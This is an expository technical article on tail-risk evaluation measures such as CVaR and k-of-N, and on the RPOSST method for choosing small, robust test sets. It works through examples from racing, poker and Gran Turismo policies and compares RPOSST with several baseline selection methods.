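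The pattern of weights affects how hard a measure is to optimise. Chen and Bowling studied how to choose policies for environments whose rules are uncertain, such as treating a patient whose response to a drug is unknown. Optimising VaR here is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient general method would also solve a large class of hard problems. Chen and Bowling proved that efficient approximation is possible when the weights never increase from a worse position to a better one and change smoothly apart from a limited number of jumps. CVaR satisfies this condition, but VaR doesn't. They conjecture that some form of the condition is also necessary.

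### The k-of-N measure

Chen and Bowling also introduced the k-of-N measure, which is the expected average of the k worst outcomes among N drawn at random. It equals the mean when k equals N, and is close to the maximum loss when k is 1 and N is large.

The fraction k/N corresponds to η, but only approximately when N is small. The table shows results for several versions with k/N = 20%, using samples drawn with replacement from the ten losses.

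| Measure | Value for the ten losses | Weight outside the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 0.65 | 33% |
| 2-of-10 | 0.70 | 24% |
| 10-of-50 | 0.77 | 11% |
| 200-of-1,000 | 0.79 | 3% |
| CVaR, η = 20% | 0.80 | 0% |

There is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that five random outcomes include none from the worst fifth of the distribution, in which case the worst of the five is a fairly mild loss. In larger samples, the share of outcomes from the worst fifth varies less, and nearly all of the k worst outcomes come from that fifth. The k-of-N measure therefore approaches CVaR as N grows with k/N fixed.

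Measures with the same ratio k/N can favor different policies. Chen and Bowling tried 1-of-5 and 10-of-50 on a simplified model of diabetes, in which a policy chooses three insulin doses a day for patients who respond differently. Across more than 10,000 simulated variations, the 10-of-50 policy did slightly better than the 1-of-5 policy in the worst 20% but gave up more performance in the rest. Reporting only the ratio k/N therefore omits information that affects the result.

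Morrill and colleagues use k-of-N measures to select tests. In their version, each outcome is a reference model paired with a set of target weights, and the loss is the test score error for that pair. The tail therefore covers both models and opinions about what matters.

### Pass/fail results

CVaR is much less useful when each outcome is simply a pass or a fail. Give a pass a loss of 0 and a fail a loss of 1, and let p be the failure rate. If p is less than η, the tail contains all the failures and some passes, so its average is p/η. If p is at least η, the tail contains nothing but failures. Hence

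CVaR = min(1, p/η)

When a model's failure rate is below η, its CVaR is just the failure rate divided by η. With η = 5%, for example, models that fail 1% and 2% of the time have CVaRs of 20% and 40%. Once the failure rate reaches η, CVaR is 100%, so it doesn't distinguish a model that fails 6% of the time from one that fails 60% of the time. Changing η only moves this threshold.

Graded scores can have the same problem. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, prove that CVaR depends only on the mean when less than a share η of outcomes fall short of the best possible result. If the best result has a loss of 0, CVaR is then the mean loss divided by η. For a model that gets a perfect score on 97% of cases, CVaR over the worst 5% therefore adds no information beyond the mean, however finely the evaluator grades the other 3%.

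In experiments, they estimated the CVaR of language models that review and revise an answer over several steps. Their method runs a small pilot, then spends more of the testing budget on the steps whose uncertainty matters most for CVaR. They compared it with a version that targeted the mean. Both versions also spent part of the budget on the steps the models reached most often. On multiple-choice questions with heavy penalties for confident mistakes, the CVaR version estimated CVaR more accurately in 23 of 24 settings. On numerical questions about financial reports, the two targets typically required the same allocation, and the mean version was more accurate in 15 of 16 settings. The financial answers were scored by the size of the error, so graded scores alone were not enough to make a tail-specific method worthwhile.

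The racing example in the first section gave the percentage of 50 races that each policy finished without a collision. An evaluator could treat each race as a separate pass or fail, or use each test case's failure rate as its loss. With η = 20% and the target weights from that example, the two approaches give very different results.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean failure rate | 18% | 19% | 15% |
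| CVaR over single races | 90% | 95% | 75% |
| CVaR over test cases | 55% | 37% | 21% |

The second row is the first multiplied by five. The third row adds information by showing that model A is slightly better than B on average but much worse on its hardest cases.

However, estimating failure rates from too few runs can make a tail appear where none exists. Suppose every case in a large pool has a true failure rate of 10%. If the evaluator runs each case five times, the 5% of cases with the most failures will appear to fail about 44% of the time by chance. With 50 runs per case, the worst 5% will still appear to fail about 20% of the time. The evaluator can avoid this error by identifying the worst cases with one set of runs and measuring their failure rate with a fresh set.

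Taking the tail over groups also avoids the trap. The speech recogniser described earlier got 5% of recordings wrong overall, but 32% for the tenth of speakers with a particular accent. With η = 10%, the CVaR over recordings is 50%, which is just ten times the overall error rate. The CVaR over the two groups of speakers is 32%, which is the error rate for speakers with that accent and so exposes the problem. When the tail is over models, the trap rarely arises, because errors in test scores already vary in size.

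### How many cases the tail needs

The obvious way to estimate CVaR from a random sample of n cases is to average the worst nη of them. With 1,000 cases and η = 1%, that leaves ten. For large samples, the standard error of this estimate is roughly

SD[(L − VaR)₊] / (η√n)

where SD is the standard deviation. For the ten-loss distribution with η = 15%, this is 0.80/√n, whereas the standard error of the mean is 0.30/√n. A random sample of 100 therefore gives the mean to within a standard error of 0.03 and the CVaR to within 0.08. Matching the precision of the mean would take about seven times as many cases.

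The approximation needs care when many outcomes have the same loss. Bourigault and colleagues require the edge of the tail to fall strictly inside a block of equal outcomes, so that small sampling errors don't move the VaR. The ten losses meet this condition at η = 15%. At η = 20%, the edge falls exactly between 0.3 and 0.6, so the usual confidence intervals may be wrong.

Small samples also give an estimate that is too low on average. The k-of-N table shows by how much, because the estimate is the average of the k worst of N sampled outcomes. An evaluator who runs five cases and reports the worst one will report 0.65 on average, when the true worst-20% average is 0.80. With 50 cases, the average estimate is 0.77.

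Guarantees that hold for any distribution require far more data. For losses between 0 and 1, Curi and colleagues give a bound on the error proportional to 1/(η√n). For a single model, 10,000 cases and η = 5%, the bound at 95% confidence is about 0.38, compared with 0.02 for the mean. Typical errors are much smaller, because the standard error of CVaR for such losses can't be much above 1/√(nη), or 0.045 here. The bound still matters to anyone who wants a guarantee about the worst 5% without making assumptions about the losses.

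Estimates are least stable when losses have heavy tails, meaning that extremely large values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, studied this case. They assume only that the average of L^(1+λ) is finite, for some λ between 0 and 1. Smaller values of λ allow more extreme losses. The error in the estimated CVaR then shrinks in proportion to

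(1/η) × (1/n)^(λ/(1+λ))

When λ = 1, which corresponds to a finite variance, halving the error takes four times as many cases, as it does for a mean. It takes eight times as many when λ = 0.5 and 32 times as many when λ = 0.25. Mulumudi and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for choosing the model with the lowest CVaR, so no method can improve on this rate without stronger assumptions.

Most benchmark scores lie between 0 and 1 and can't have heavy tails in this sense. The problem arises with losses measured in money, hours of downtime or relative numerical error. An evaluator can remove it by capping the loss, but then a serious failure and a catastrophic one may get the same score. Any claim about losses larger than those observed requires assumptions about the shape of the tail, which is the subject of extreme value theory.

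Heavy tails can also make comparisons between models unstable. Mulumudi and colleagues construct an example in which one of two models truly has the lower CVaR, but at any sample size there is some chance that adding or removing a single observation reverses which model looks better. That chance falls as the sample grows, but only slowly when the tails are very heavy. The example proves that this can happen, but doesn't show how often real comparisons are this fragile. An evaluator can test a particular comparison by leaving out each of the worst cases in turn and checking whether the ranking changes.

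Statisticians have developed estimators that are less sensitive to extreme values. Holland and Haress (2020), in *Learning with CVaR-based feedback under potentially heavy tails*, use half the data to estimate the VaR and the other half to average the losses beyond it. For the averaging, they suggest methods such as the median of means, which divides the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. Their error bound has one term for the averaging and another for the error in estimating the VaR, and both grow in proportion to 1/η.

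These estimators suit someone who regards an extreme value as an accident of sampling, but for an evaluator looking for failures, that value may be the most important result in the test. One enormous loss among 1,000 results affects only one block, and the median of means may hardly change, so it makes sense to report the estimate only alongside the worst individual cases.

Extreme values can also come from mistakes in the test. For losses between 0 and 1, errors in a share ε of the results can change CVaR by up to ε/η. If 1% of a test's labels are wrong, a perfect model has a mean loss of 0.01 but a CVaR of 0.20 at η = 5%. Mulumudi and colleagues find that even a robust estimator cannot avoid some error from corrupted data, and that this error also grows as η shrinks. Checking the labels is a more direct solution and takes little work, since the worst 5% of a 1,000-case test is only 50 cases.

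## Choosing a small test that stays accurate for the worst-case models

In February 2023, Sony AI released a racing policy called GT Sophy in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo 7 for a limited time. *RPOSST* (2023), Sony AI's blog post about choosing that policy, explains that the developers wanted a fixed, reusable test so that they could track progress while the policies and the requirements kept changing.

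Morrill and colleagues developed robust population optimization for a small set of test cases (RPOSST) to choose small tests that stay accurate for the worst-case models. It takes a result matrix, a test size m and a set of scenarios, each with a probability. Each scenario combines one reference model with one set of target weights. RPOSST returns m test cases and a weight for each, and tries to minimize the test's error in the scenarios where that error is largest. Because these scenarios are combinations of models and target weights, RPOSST doesn't simply pick the hardest test cases.

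In a small example from a poster by Morrill and colleagues, five models race against five opponents, ordered from weakest to strongest, and results range from −1 to 1.

| Test case | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opponent 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opponent 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Opponent 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
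| Opponent 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| *Full test score* | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A test against opponent 3 alone is never off by more than 0.6. A test against opponent 5 alone, the hardest, separates model 5 from the rest, but it gives model 4 a score of −1 when its full score is 0.4, an error of 1.4. The best pair, opponents 2 and 4 with equal weights, reduces the largest error to 0.2. Opponents 1, 3 and 5 reduce it to 0.07 with weights of about 27%, 47% and 27%, or to 0.13 with equal weights.

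### One round of the game

The test score error for reference model j with target weights σ is

| Σ wᵢAᵢⱼ − Σ σᵢAᵢⱼ |

where Aᵢⱼ is the model's result on case i and wᵢ is that case's weight in the short test. The weight is zero for every case left out.

The target weights can affect this error as much as the model does. In the racing example from the first section, suppose the designers can't agree on how much wet races should count. They could include both the original target weights and a set that counts all five cases equally. Model A's full score is 82 with the original weights but 72 with equal ones, because A does so badly on a wet track with an aggressive rival. The test made of cases 2 and 3 was never off by more than 3 points with the original weights, but it overestimates A by 13 with equal ones. No test, however many cases it has, can guarantee an error below 5 points here, because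 no single score for A is less than 5 points from both 82 and 72.

RPOSST searches for a test by simulating a game between a test builder, who wants a small error, and an adversary, who wants a large one. A round has four steps:

1. The test builder proposes m cases and their weights.
2. The computer draws N scenarios at random, according to their probabilities.
3. The adversary keeps the k scenarios with the largest errors.
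4. The test builder adjusts the weights to reduce the average error over those k scenarios.

The expected value of the average in step 4 is the k-of-N measure described earlier. Morrill and colleagues warn that setting k = N, which leaves the adversary no choice, amounts to assuming that future models will be the same as the reference models.

### Regret matching+

The test builder adjusts the weights with regret matching+, an algorithm that Tammelin introduced for poker in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (2014). For each case, the algorithm keeps a running total of "regret", a measure of how much better the test would have done with more weight on that case.

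Suppose the test builder starts with cases 1 and 5, equally weighted, and the adversary can choose any of six scenarios (three models, each with two sets of target weights). The largest error is 22 points, for model A with the original target weights. A finishes 100% of races without a collision in case 1 and 20% in case 5, so its score is 60. This score is too low, so the algorithm uses A's result on each case as that case's value, which is 1.0 for case 1 and 0.2 for case 5. Each case's regret is its value minus the weighted average of 0.6, which gives 0.4 for case 1 and −0.4 for case 5. The algorithm adds the regrets to running totals, which start at zero, and replaces any negative total with zero. The new weights are proportional to the resulting totals of 0.4 and 0, so case 1 gets all the weight.

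That overcorrects. A now scores 100, 28 points above its full score with equal target weights. Since the score is too high, the values change sign to −1.0 and −0.2. The average is −1.0, so the regrets are 0 and 0.8, and the totals become 0.4 and 0.8. Case 5 therefore gets two-thirds of the weight in the third round.

| Round | Weight on case 1 | Weight on case 5 | Model A's score | Largest error |
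|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 60 | 22 |
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 100 | 28 |
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 47 | 35 |
| 4 | 64% | 36% | 71 | 11 |

The error rises twice before it falls. With enough rounds, the best result so far approaches the lowest possible error of 5 points, which requires putting about 71% of the weight on case 1.

Ordinary regret matching keeps negative totals. In the second round it would have added 0.8 to −0.4 for case 5, giving both cases a total of 0.4 and equal weights. Replacing negative totals with zero lets a case that did badly early recover sooner. The faster response makes the third round worse in this example, but it usually helps. In Tammelin's experiments on one-card poker, an algorithm using regret matching+ converged more than ten times faster than its predecessor. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that researchers later used the algorithm to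 solve limit Texas hold'em. Morrill and colleagues note that the Hedge method has a better theoretical guarantee but tends to perform worse in practice.

RPOSST updates the weights separately for every possible set of m cases, then chooses one set. The racing example has ten possible pairs, and four of them can reach the minimum error of 5 points. One of these four, cases 3 and 4, leaves out the case that A fails most often.

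### Why a reusable test has to be fixed

Morrill and colleagues describe two versions of the game. In the simultaneous version, the adversary chooses scenarios without knowing which cases the test builder has picked. In the sequential version, the adversary sees those cases before choosing.

Hiding the cases lets the test builder benefit from picking them at random. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, a test against any one fixed opponent misjudges two of the three players by 50 percentage points. If the test builder picks the opponent at random, each player has a two-in-three chance of being misjudged by 50 points and a one-in-three chance of being judged correctly. The largest average error for any player therefore falls from 50 points to about 33.

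An evaluator would have to draw a new opponent for every test, so developers comparing two policies couldn't tell whether one was better or had only drawn an easier opponent. The player who always chooses paper, for example, would score 100% against rock, 50% against paper and 0% against scissors. In the sequential version, picking at random has no advantage, because the adversary can respond to whichever cases come up. The evaluator can therefore use one set of cases and weights for every future model, as the Gran Turismo developers needed. The rest of this section is about the sequential version.

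### Choosing among noisy candidates

When each round draws scenarios at random, a candidate test may look bad only because the draw contained scenarios that are difficult for any short test. RPOSST therefore has to compare the candidates over many draws, which it does with Successive Rejects, an algorithm from *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* by Audibert, Bubeck and Munos. The algorithm tries to find the best of several options with uncertain payoffs, called "arms", in a limited number of tries.

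Successive Rejects divides the draws into phases and drops the worst remaining candidate after each phase. With four candidates and 100 draws, it evaluates each candidate on 16 draws and drops the worst. It gives the other three 5 more draws each and drops another, then gives the last two 10 more each and picks the better one. The final two get 31 draws each, whereas an equal division would give every candidate 25.

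The chance of missing the best candidate falls exponentially with the number of draws, but it can start high if there are many candidates. Suppose the best of 1,035 candidates beats every other by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound proved by Audibert and colleagues then requires about 47 million draws to keep the chance of a mistake below 5%. But each draw only looks up numbers in the result matrix, so no model has to run again. Candidates with closer scores take even more draws to separate, but confusing them does little harm.

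Random draws also make it hard to tell which round produced the best weights. The error can rise from one round to the next, as in the table above, so the last round isn't a safe choice. The random version of RPOSST takes its weights from a round picked at random.

A deterministic version avoids both problems when the list of scenarios is finite. The computer calculates the error in every scenario, and the adversary takes scenarios from the worst downwards until their probabilities add up to η. This makes the objective the CVaR of the test score error. The 46 reference models and four sets of target weights give 184 scenarios. With equal probabilities and η = 1%, the tail contains 1.84 scenarios, so the worst counts in full and the second-worst gets 84% as much weight. Because the computer can compare candidates exactly, it keeps the best combination of cases and weights from any round without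 using Successive Rejects.

### What the guarantee covers

Morrill and colleagues prove that after T rounds, the deterministic version's CVaR exceeds the lowest value possible for any m-case test by at most an amount proportional to √(m/T). If all results lie between 0 and 1, this bound is 2√(m/T). They ran 500 rounds in their experiments, so the bound for a two-case test is 0.126, or about 13 percentage points. Halving it would take four times as many rounds, and reducing it to one percentage point would take 80,000.

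The actual gap may be much smaller than this limit, and the linear program from the previous section can remove it by finding the exact weights with the lowest CVaR for a fixed set of cases. Regret matching+ is convenient because it is simple and can handle random draws, but the deterministic version could use the linear program instead.

The random version has a weaker guarantee, which holds only with a certain probability. If the developers want 90% confidence that the randomly picked round was good, that alone multiplies the limit by ten.

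Both guarantees compare the test with the best possible test of the same size, which may itself be inaccurate. In rock-paper-scissors, even the best fixed opponent gives errors of 50 points. The guarantees also assume that the result matrix is exact, but in Gran Turismo each pair of policies raced 20 times, so the observed win rate between two evenly matched policies has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

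### Are new models mixtures of old ones?

So far the guarantee applies only to the reference models. Morrill and colleagues extend it to future models, provided each one is a mixture of reference models. Before each race, a mixture picks one of the reference models at random, with fixed probabilities, and drives as that model would. Its average result on each case is therefore a weighted average of the reference models' results, with the same weights for every case.

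The errors combine in the same way. With the original target weights, the test made of cases 2 and 3 overestimates model A by 3 points and underestimates model C by 2, so it overestimates an equal mixture of them by 0.5. The error for a mixture cannot exceed the largest error among the models in it. Strictly, this argument needs a limit on the largest error, but CVaR only limits the average error in the tail. With the 184 scenarios above and η = 1%, the largest error could be up to 1.84 times the CVaR.

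Newly trained models will seldom meet the condition exactly. A mixture can't do better on any case than the best reference model, so a new model fails the condition if it beats every reference model on even one case, and developers train new models to beat existing ones. A model that never does so will usually fail too, because a single set of probabilities would have to reproduce its results on every case, which is very unlikely when there are more cases than reference models.

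The test can then badly misjudge a new model. Suppose a new model D finishes all its races without a collision in case 1, 76% in case 5 and 60% in each of the other three. The test made of cases 1 and 5, with 71% of the weight on case 1, is never off by more than 5 points for A, B and C. But it gives D a score of 93, while D's full score with the original target weights is 74.

Small departures from the condition add limited error. If a model's result on every case is within 3 points of some mixture's, its scores on the short and full tests are each within 3 points of the mixture's, so the largest possible error rises by at most 6 points. In practice, the short test's reliability for new models depends on how close they are to being mixtures.

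Morrill and colleagues recommend reference models that are either diverse, including extreme ones, or produced in the same way as the future candidates. In Gran Turismo, 43 of the 46 policies were snapshots from a single training run. Later snapshots from similar runs may well resemble mixtures of them, but there is less reason to expect this after a change in the reward or the network's design. The guarantees justify confidence in the test only for models close to a mixture of the reference models, although Sony AI says they give confidence "even on unseen test-takers".

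Experiments with other selection methods on language models suggest that a jump in ability reduces accuracy more than an unfamiliar model family does. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) used 30 reference models to select 10% of the questions in several benchmarks. When the reference models resembled the tested models, their own method had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 2.8 for a random sample. Its error was also 1.5 points for a model family missing from the reference models. When they drew the reference models from the weaker half and tested the strongest 30%, its error rose to 10.5 points, compared with 3.1 for a random sample.

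Their method predicts scores with a regression, which may extrapolate poorly. But Anchor Points, which, like RPOSST, returns a fixed set of weighted cases, also did badly on the stronger models, with an average error of 9.0 points. One likely reason is that, as with adaptive testing, questions that all the reference models get wrong can't be told apart from those models' results. Bowyer and colleagues did not test RPOSST, but it has the same limitation.

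The selection method also affects how well a test works for newer models. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) chose whole benchmarks using older models, then predicted the results of models released later. A method that picks benchmarks to represent all the others remained the best or close to it, while one based on mutual information fell behind.

### The cost of a longer test

Checking every possible test is easy when the pool and the test are small. There are 1,035 ways to choose two opponents from 46, and 500 rounds of RPOSST took about 90 seconds in Gran Turismo. Filling in the result matrix takes more work, because racing every pair of the 46 policies 20 times requires 20,700 races. Testing a new policy then takes 40 races against two opponents instead of 920 against the full pool. This saves 880 races per policy, so after 24 new policies the total saved exceeds the number run to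 fill in the matrix.

The number of possible tests soon becomes unmanageable as m grows.

| Cases in pool | Cases in test | Possible tests | Tests checked when adding one case at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 2 | 1,035 | 91 |
| 46 | 3 | 15,180 | 135 |
| 46 | 10 | 4.1 billion | 415 |
| 5,000 | 100 | over 10^211 | 495,050 |

*Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that finding the subset that best reproduces a benchmark's score is NP-hard. A faster computer won't solve this problem for benchmarks with thousands of questions.

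The workaround is to run RPOSST in a loop. The first run picks one or a few cases. Each later run keeps the cases already chosen, adds more, and readjusts all the weights, until the test has m cases. Like other greedy procedures, this one may miss the best test.

In the five-opponent example, adding cases one at a time can give a much less accurate test. The best single case is opponent 3, with a largest error of 0.6. Adding a second opponent leaves the error at 0.6, because opponent 3 gives model 2 a score of −1 and model 4 a score of 1, and no other single opponent corrects both. Opponents 2 and 4 together would have achieved 0.2. All four possible second opponents are tied, but the choice between them affects the next step. After opponent 1 or 5, a third case can reduce the error to 0.07, but after opponent 2 or 4 the best possible is 0.2. Adding two cases at a time would avoid starting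 with opponent 3, but it requires checking more combinations.

Long tests can also match the reference models' full scores exactly but be inaccurate on new models, a problem that no search method can solve. With one set of target weights and r reference models, some test of at most r + 1 cases always gives every reference model exactly its full score. This follows from Carathéodory's theorem, a geometric result about weighted averages. With 30 reference models, 31 questions are enough. A search over 100-question tests would therefore find many with zero error on the reference models and have no basis for choosing between them, even though their accuracy on new models could differ greatly. An evaluator can guard against this by holding back some of the reference models to check the finished test.

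*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes BestRand, a search method that takes less work but doesn't try to find the best test. It draws a pool of questions four times the size of the final test and runs five reference models on it. It then draws 128 random tests from this pool, with all questions weighted equally, and keeps the one whose scores for the five models best match their scores on the pool. For a 100-question test, this takes 2,000 answers from the reference models.

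One variant of BestRand picks the test with the smallest maximum error across the five models, which is minimax selection limited to 128 candidates. It did about as well as the standard version, which uses the sum of squared errors. However, Ling and colleagues mainly compared methods by average error, which could hide an advantage for the models whose scores were estimated least accurately. BestRand also beat random sampling when the reference models were weaker than the models being tested, with an average error of 1.74 points against 2.02.

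### Related methods since 2023

RPOSST appears to have had few direct successors. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten language model benchmarks, groups methods that choose a fixed test from earlier models' results under the name "historical-response compression". RPOSST fits that description, but most such methods aim for a low average error.

In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Betten, Mazouni and colleagues also use several policies to choose test cases for later policies, an idea they believed to be new. They want to find weaknesses that policies have in common. They rate the difficulty of each case by the share of policies that fail it, and reject any case that every policy fails, since it may be impossible. To keep the test varied, they group cases by the behaviour each case produces and keep the hardest in each group. If only a result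 of 1 counts as a pass in the five-opponent example, this method would reject opponent 5, because every model fails against it, and rate opponent 4 the hardest, because only model 5 passes. RPOSST would choose opponent 3, which half of the other models beat.

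## The simpler methods RPOSST was compared with, and the results

Morrill and colleagues compared RPOSST with five simpler methods that choose cases from the same result matrix but lack some of RPOSST's features, such as adjustable weights or the focus on the worst scenarios.

### Five baselines

Minimax uniform checks every possible set of m cases, weights the cases in each set equally, and keeps the set with the smallest worst-case error across scenarios, where a scenario is a reference model paired with a set of target weights. RPOSST reduces to this method when η shrinks to zero and the weights stay equal.

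Two of the baselines each guard against only one source of uncertainty. "Minimax over models only" uses the largest error for any model, but weights every case in the full test equally. "Minimax over target weights only" averages the error over the models, then uses the worst set of target weights. "Miniaverage uniform" guards against neither source and picks the cases with the lowest average error across models, again weighting every case in the full test equally.

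Iterative minimax guards against both sources but adds one case at a time, like the greedy procedures in educational testing. It can pick the same case more than once, which gives that case more weight. If two of its three picks are the same opponent, that opponent gets two-thirds of the weight. Repeating a pick helps little in a two-case test, because it leaves only one distinct case.

| Method | What it minimizes | Weights on the chosen cases |
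|---|---|---|
| RPOSST | Average error in the worst fraction η of scenarios | Adjustable |
| Minimax uniform | Largest error in any scenario | Equal |
| Minimax over models only | Largest error for any model | Equal |
| Minimax over target weights only | Largest average error for any set of target weights | Equal |
| Miniaverage uniform | Average error over models | Equal |
| Iterative minimax | Largest error in any scenario, one case at a time | Equal unless a case repeats |

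Some benchmark builders use a method similar to Miniaverage. *ChartAct* (2026), a benchmark for understanding dynamic charts, includes a subset of 300 cases chosen to minimize a weighted sum of four terms. The term with the most weight is the average difference between the pilot models' accuracy on the subset and their accuracy on the whole benchmark.

### An example where the methods disagree

Suppose three models have these results on four cases, and the full test counts every case equally.

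| Model | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Full test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| R | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A short test of two equally weighted cases has these errors:

| Short test | Error for P | Error for Q | Error for R | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
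| Cases 1 and 3 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Cases 1 and 4 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Each of the other three pairs consists of the two cases that one of these pairs leaves out, and has the same errors as that pair, but in the opposite direction.

Miniaverage selects cases 1 and 2, whose scores are exactly right for P and Q but 0.30 too high for R. Minimax selects cases 1 and 3, whose scores are off by 0.15 for every model. Minimizing CVaR can select either pair, depending on η. At η = 50%, the tail contains one and a half of the three models, so the CVaR for cases 1 and 2 is (0.30 + 0.5 × 0)/1.5 = 0.20, which is worse than the 0.15 for cases 1 and 3. At η = 80%, the CVaR for cases 1 and 2 falls to 0.125, and they become the better choice. The two pairs tie at η = 2/3.

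Halving the largest error doesn't make the test better at ranking these models. All three have the same full score, but R scores 0.30 higher than the other two on cases 1 and 2, and Q scores 0.30 lower than the other two on cases 1 and 3. Even if no score is off by more than 0.15, the gap between two models can be off by 0.30. Neither RPOSST nor any of the five baselines directly controls the error in this gap, but *ChartAct* includes a separate term for the differences between pairs of pilot models.

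With only one set of target weights, minimax uniform is the same method as minimax over models only, and miniaverage is the same as minimax over target weights only. To see how they differ with a second set, suppose the designers also want to allow for a full test that gives 40% of the weight to each of cases 1 and 4 and 10% to each of the others. On that test, the full scores are 0.71 for P and Q and 0.53 for R. Where two pairs tie, the table below lists both as possible choices.

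| Method | Cases chosen | Largest error in any of the six scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax uniform | 1 and 2 | 0.30 |
| Minimax over models only | 1 and 3, or 2 and 4 | 0.36 |
| Minimax over target weights only | 1 and 3 | 0.36 |
| Miniaverage uniform | 1 and 2, or 3 and 4 | 0.30 or 0.33 |
| Iterative minimax | 1 and 2, or 3 and 4 | 0.30 or 0.33 |
| RPOSST with a small η | 1 and 3, or 2 and 4 | 0.26 |

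Miniaverage does well here by luck, since it ignores the second set of target weights. The last row is more informative. Minimax uniform rejects cases 1 and 3 because weighting them equally makes Q's score 0.36 too low in one scenario. Putting 65% of the weight on case 1 reduces the largest error to 0.26, lower than any equally weighted pair can reach. A method that fixes the weights before choosing the cases can therefore choose the wrong cases.

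### Three games

Morrill and colleagues compared the methods on three games in which the test cases are opponents. They invented the simplest game, Racing Arrows, to imitate one car trying to pass another. The leader and the follower each secretly choose an angle between 0 and 180 degrees, where 90 degrees is straight ahead. The follower has a speed of 1 and the leader a speed of 0.8, and each player travels a distance equal to their speed times the sine of their angle. If the two angles are less than 18 degrees apart, the leader blocks the follower and wins. Otherwise, whoever travels further wins.

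No leader can block every follower. A leader that drives straight ahead blocks a follower that does the same but loses to one at 60 degrees, which travels 0.87 to the leader's 0.80. A leader at 60 degrees blocks that follower but loses to one that drives straight ahead. A result against one opponent is therefore a poor guide to results against the others, which makes the game hard for short tests. The main experiments used 50 leaders and 50 followers, each with a fixed angle. One version tested leaders against followers, and the other tested followers against leaders.

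The poker data came from 12 programs in the 2012 Annual Computer Poker Competition, where players bet fixed amounts, and 15 in the 2017 competition, where they could bet any amount. Each pair of programs played the same cards twice, swapping seats, to reduce the influence of luck.

The Gran Turismo 7 experiment used one car model for the trained policies and one track, so its test cases differ only in the opponent. The policies included the training snapshots and three drivers built into the game, with cars and tyres that made them competitive. A second version of the experiment scored a win as 1, a loss as 0 and a collision as −1 for both drivers. It left out the built-in drivers because they avoid collisions so well that the penalty would not have affected their results.

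In each game, Morrill and colleagues held out 20%, 40% or 60% of the models at random and used the rest to choose tests of one, two or three cases. They measured the test score error for the held-out models, and repeated the process for 100 random splits at each percentage. Held-out policies could still serve as opponents, but the selection methods had no access to their results as models.

The comparison used four sets of target weights. Each opponent's weight was proportional to exp(−β × the reference models' average result against that opponent), with β = 0, 1, 2 or 4. Setting β = 0 weights all opponents equally, and larger values give more weight to opponents against whom the reference models did badly. For example, if the reference models average 0.8 against one opponent and 0.2 against another, the second opponent counts 1, 1.8, 3.3 or 11 times as much as the first. RPOSST ran with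 η = 1%.

### How RPOSST did

The paper plots each method's errors in order of size, which shows how the method does on the scenarios where its errors are largest. The results below are for two-case tests with 20% of the models held out.

| Experiment | Policies | Result for RPOSST |
|---|---|---|
| Racing Arrows, both versions | 50 per role | Similar to minimax uniform, and both far better than the rest on the hardest scenarios |
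| Poker, 2012 | 12 | Among the most accurate methods |
| Poker, 2017 | 15 | Substantially more accurate than the next best method on the hardest scenarios |
| Gran Turismo, win rate | 46 | Noticeably more accurate on the four hardest scenarios |
| Gran Turismo, collision penalty | 43 | Similar to all the baselines, with larger errors than for win rate |

RPOSST was never much worse than the best baseline, and in two of the six experiments it was clearly better. Minimax uniform and iterative minimax usually came next. The methods that guard against bad scenarios generally beat miniaverage, even though the models in the comparison were not used in the selection.

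The advantage on "the four hardest scenarios" may involve fewer models than it seems to. Each held-out model appears in four scenarios, one for each set of target weights. A test that is very inaccurate for a model with one set of weights will often be inaccurate for it with the others, so the four largest errors in a split could all come from one model. The advantage would still matter to developers testing that model.

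Results were similar with tests of one or three cases and with larger held-out shares, though the methods typically differed less. Adding cases usually reduced the errors, especially for RPOSST.

Morrill and colleagues also ran Racing Arrows with 500 policies in each role and held out 96% of them. This left 20 reference models and 20 opponents to build a test for 480 new models. RPOSST was again almost always among the best methods. That is encouraging for developers who build a test once and reuse it many times. However, these policies differ only in one angle, so 20 evenly scattered ones may represent the other 480 quite well.

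The confidence intervals in the plots are weaker evidence for poker. Each split holds out 20% of the 12 programs, which is two, and there are only 66 ways to choose two from 12, so the 100 splits must include repeats. Running more splits would narrow the intervals but would not show how the methods would do with a different set of poker programs.

### Opponents 16 and 41

In the win-rate version of Gran Turismo, RPOSST chose the same two opponents, 16 and 41, in 90 of the 100 splits with 20% of the models held out.

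| Method | Most frequent pair | Splits | Second most frequent pair | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPOSST | 41 and 16 | 90 | 41 and 19 | 3 |
| Minimax uniform | 41 and 16 | 40 | 34 and 9 | 37 |
| Minimax over models only | 40 and 16 | 92 | 36 and 16 | 4 |
| Iterative minimax | 39 and 32 | 87 | 39 and 31 | 3 |
| Miniaverage uniform | 37 and 12 | 5 | 40 and 1 | 4 |
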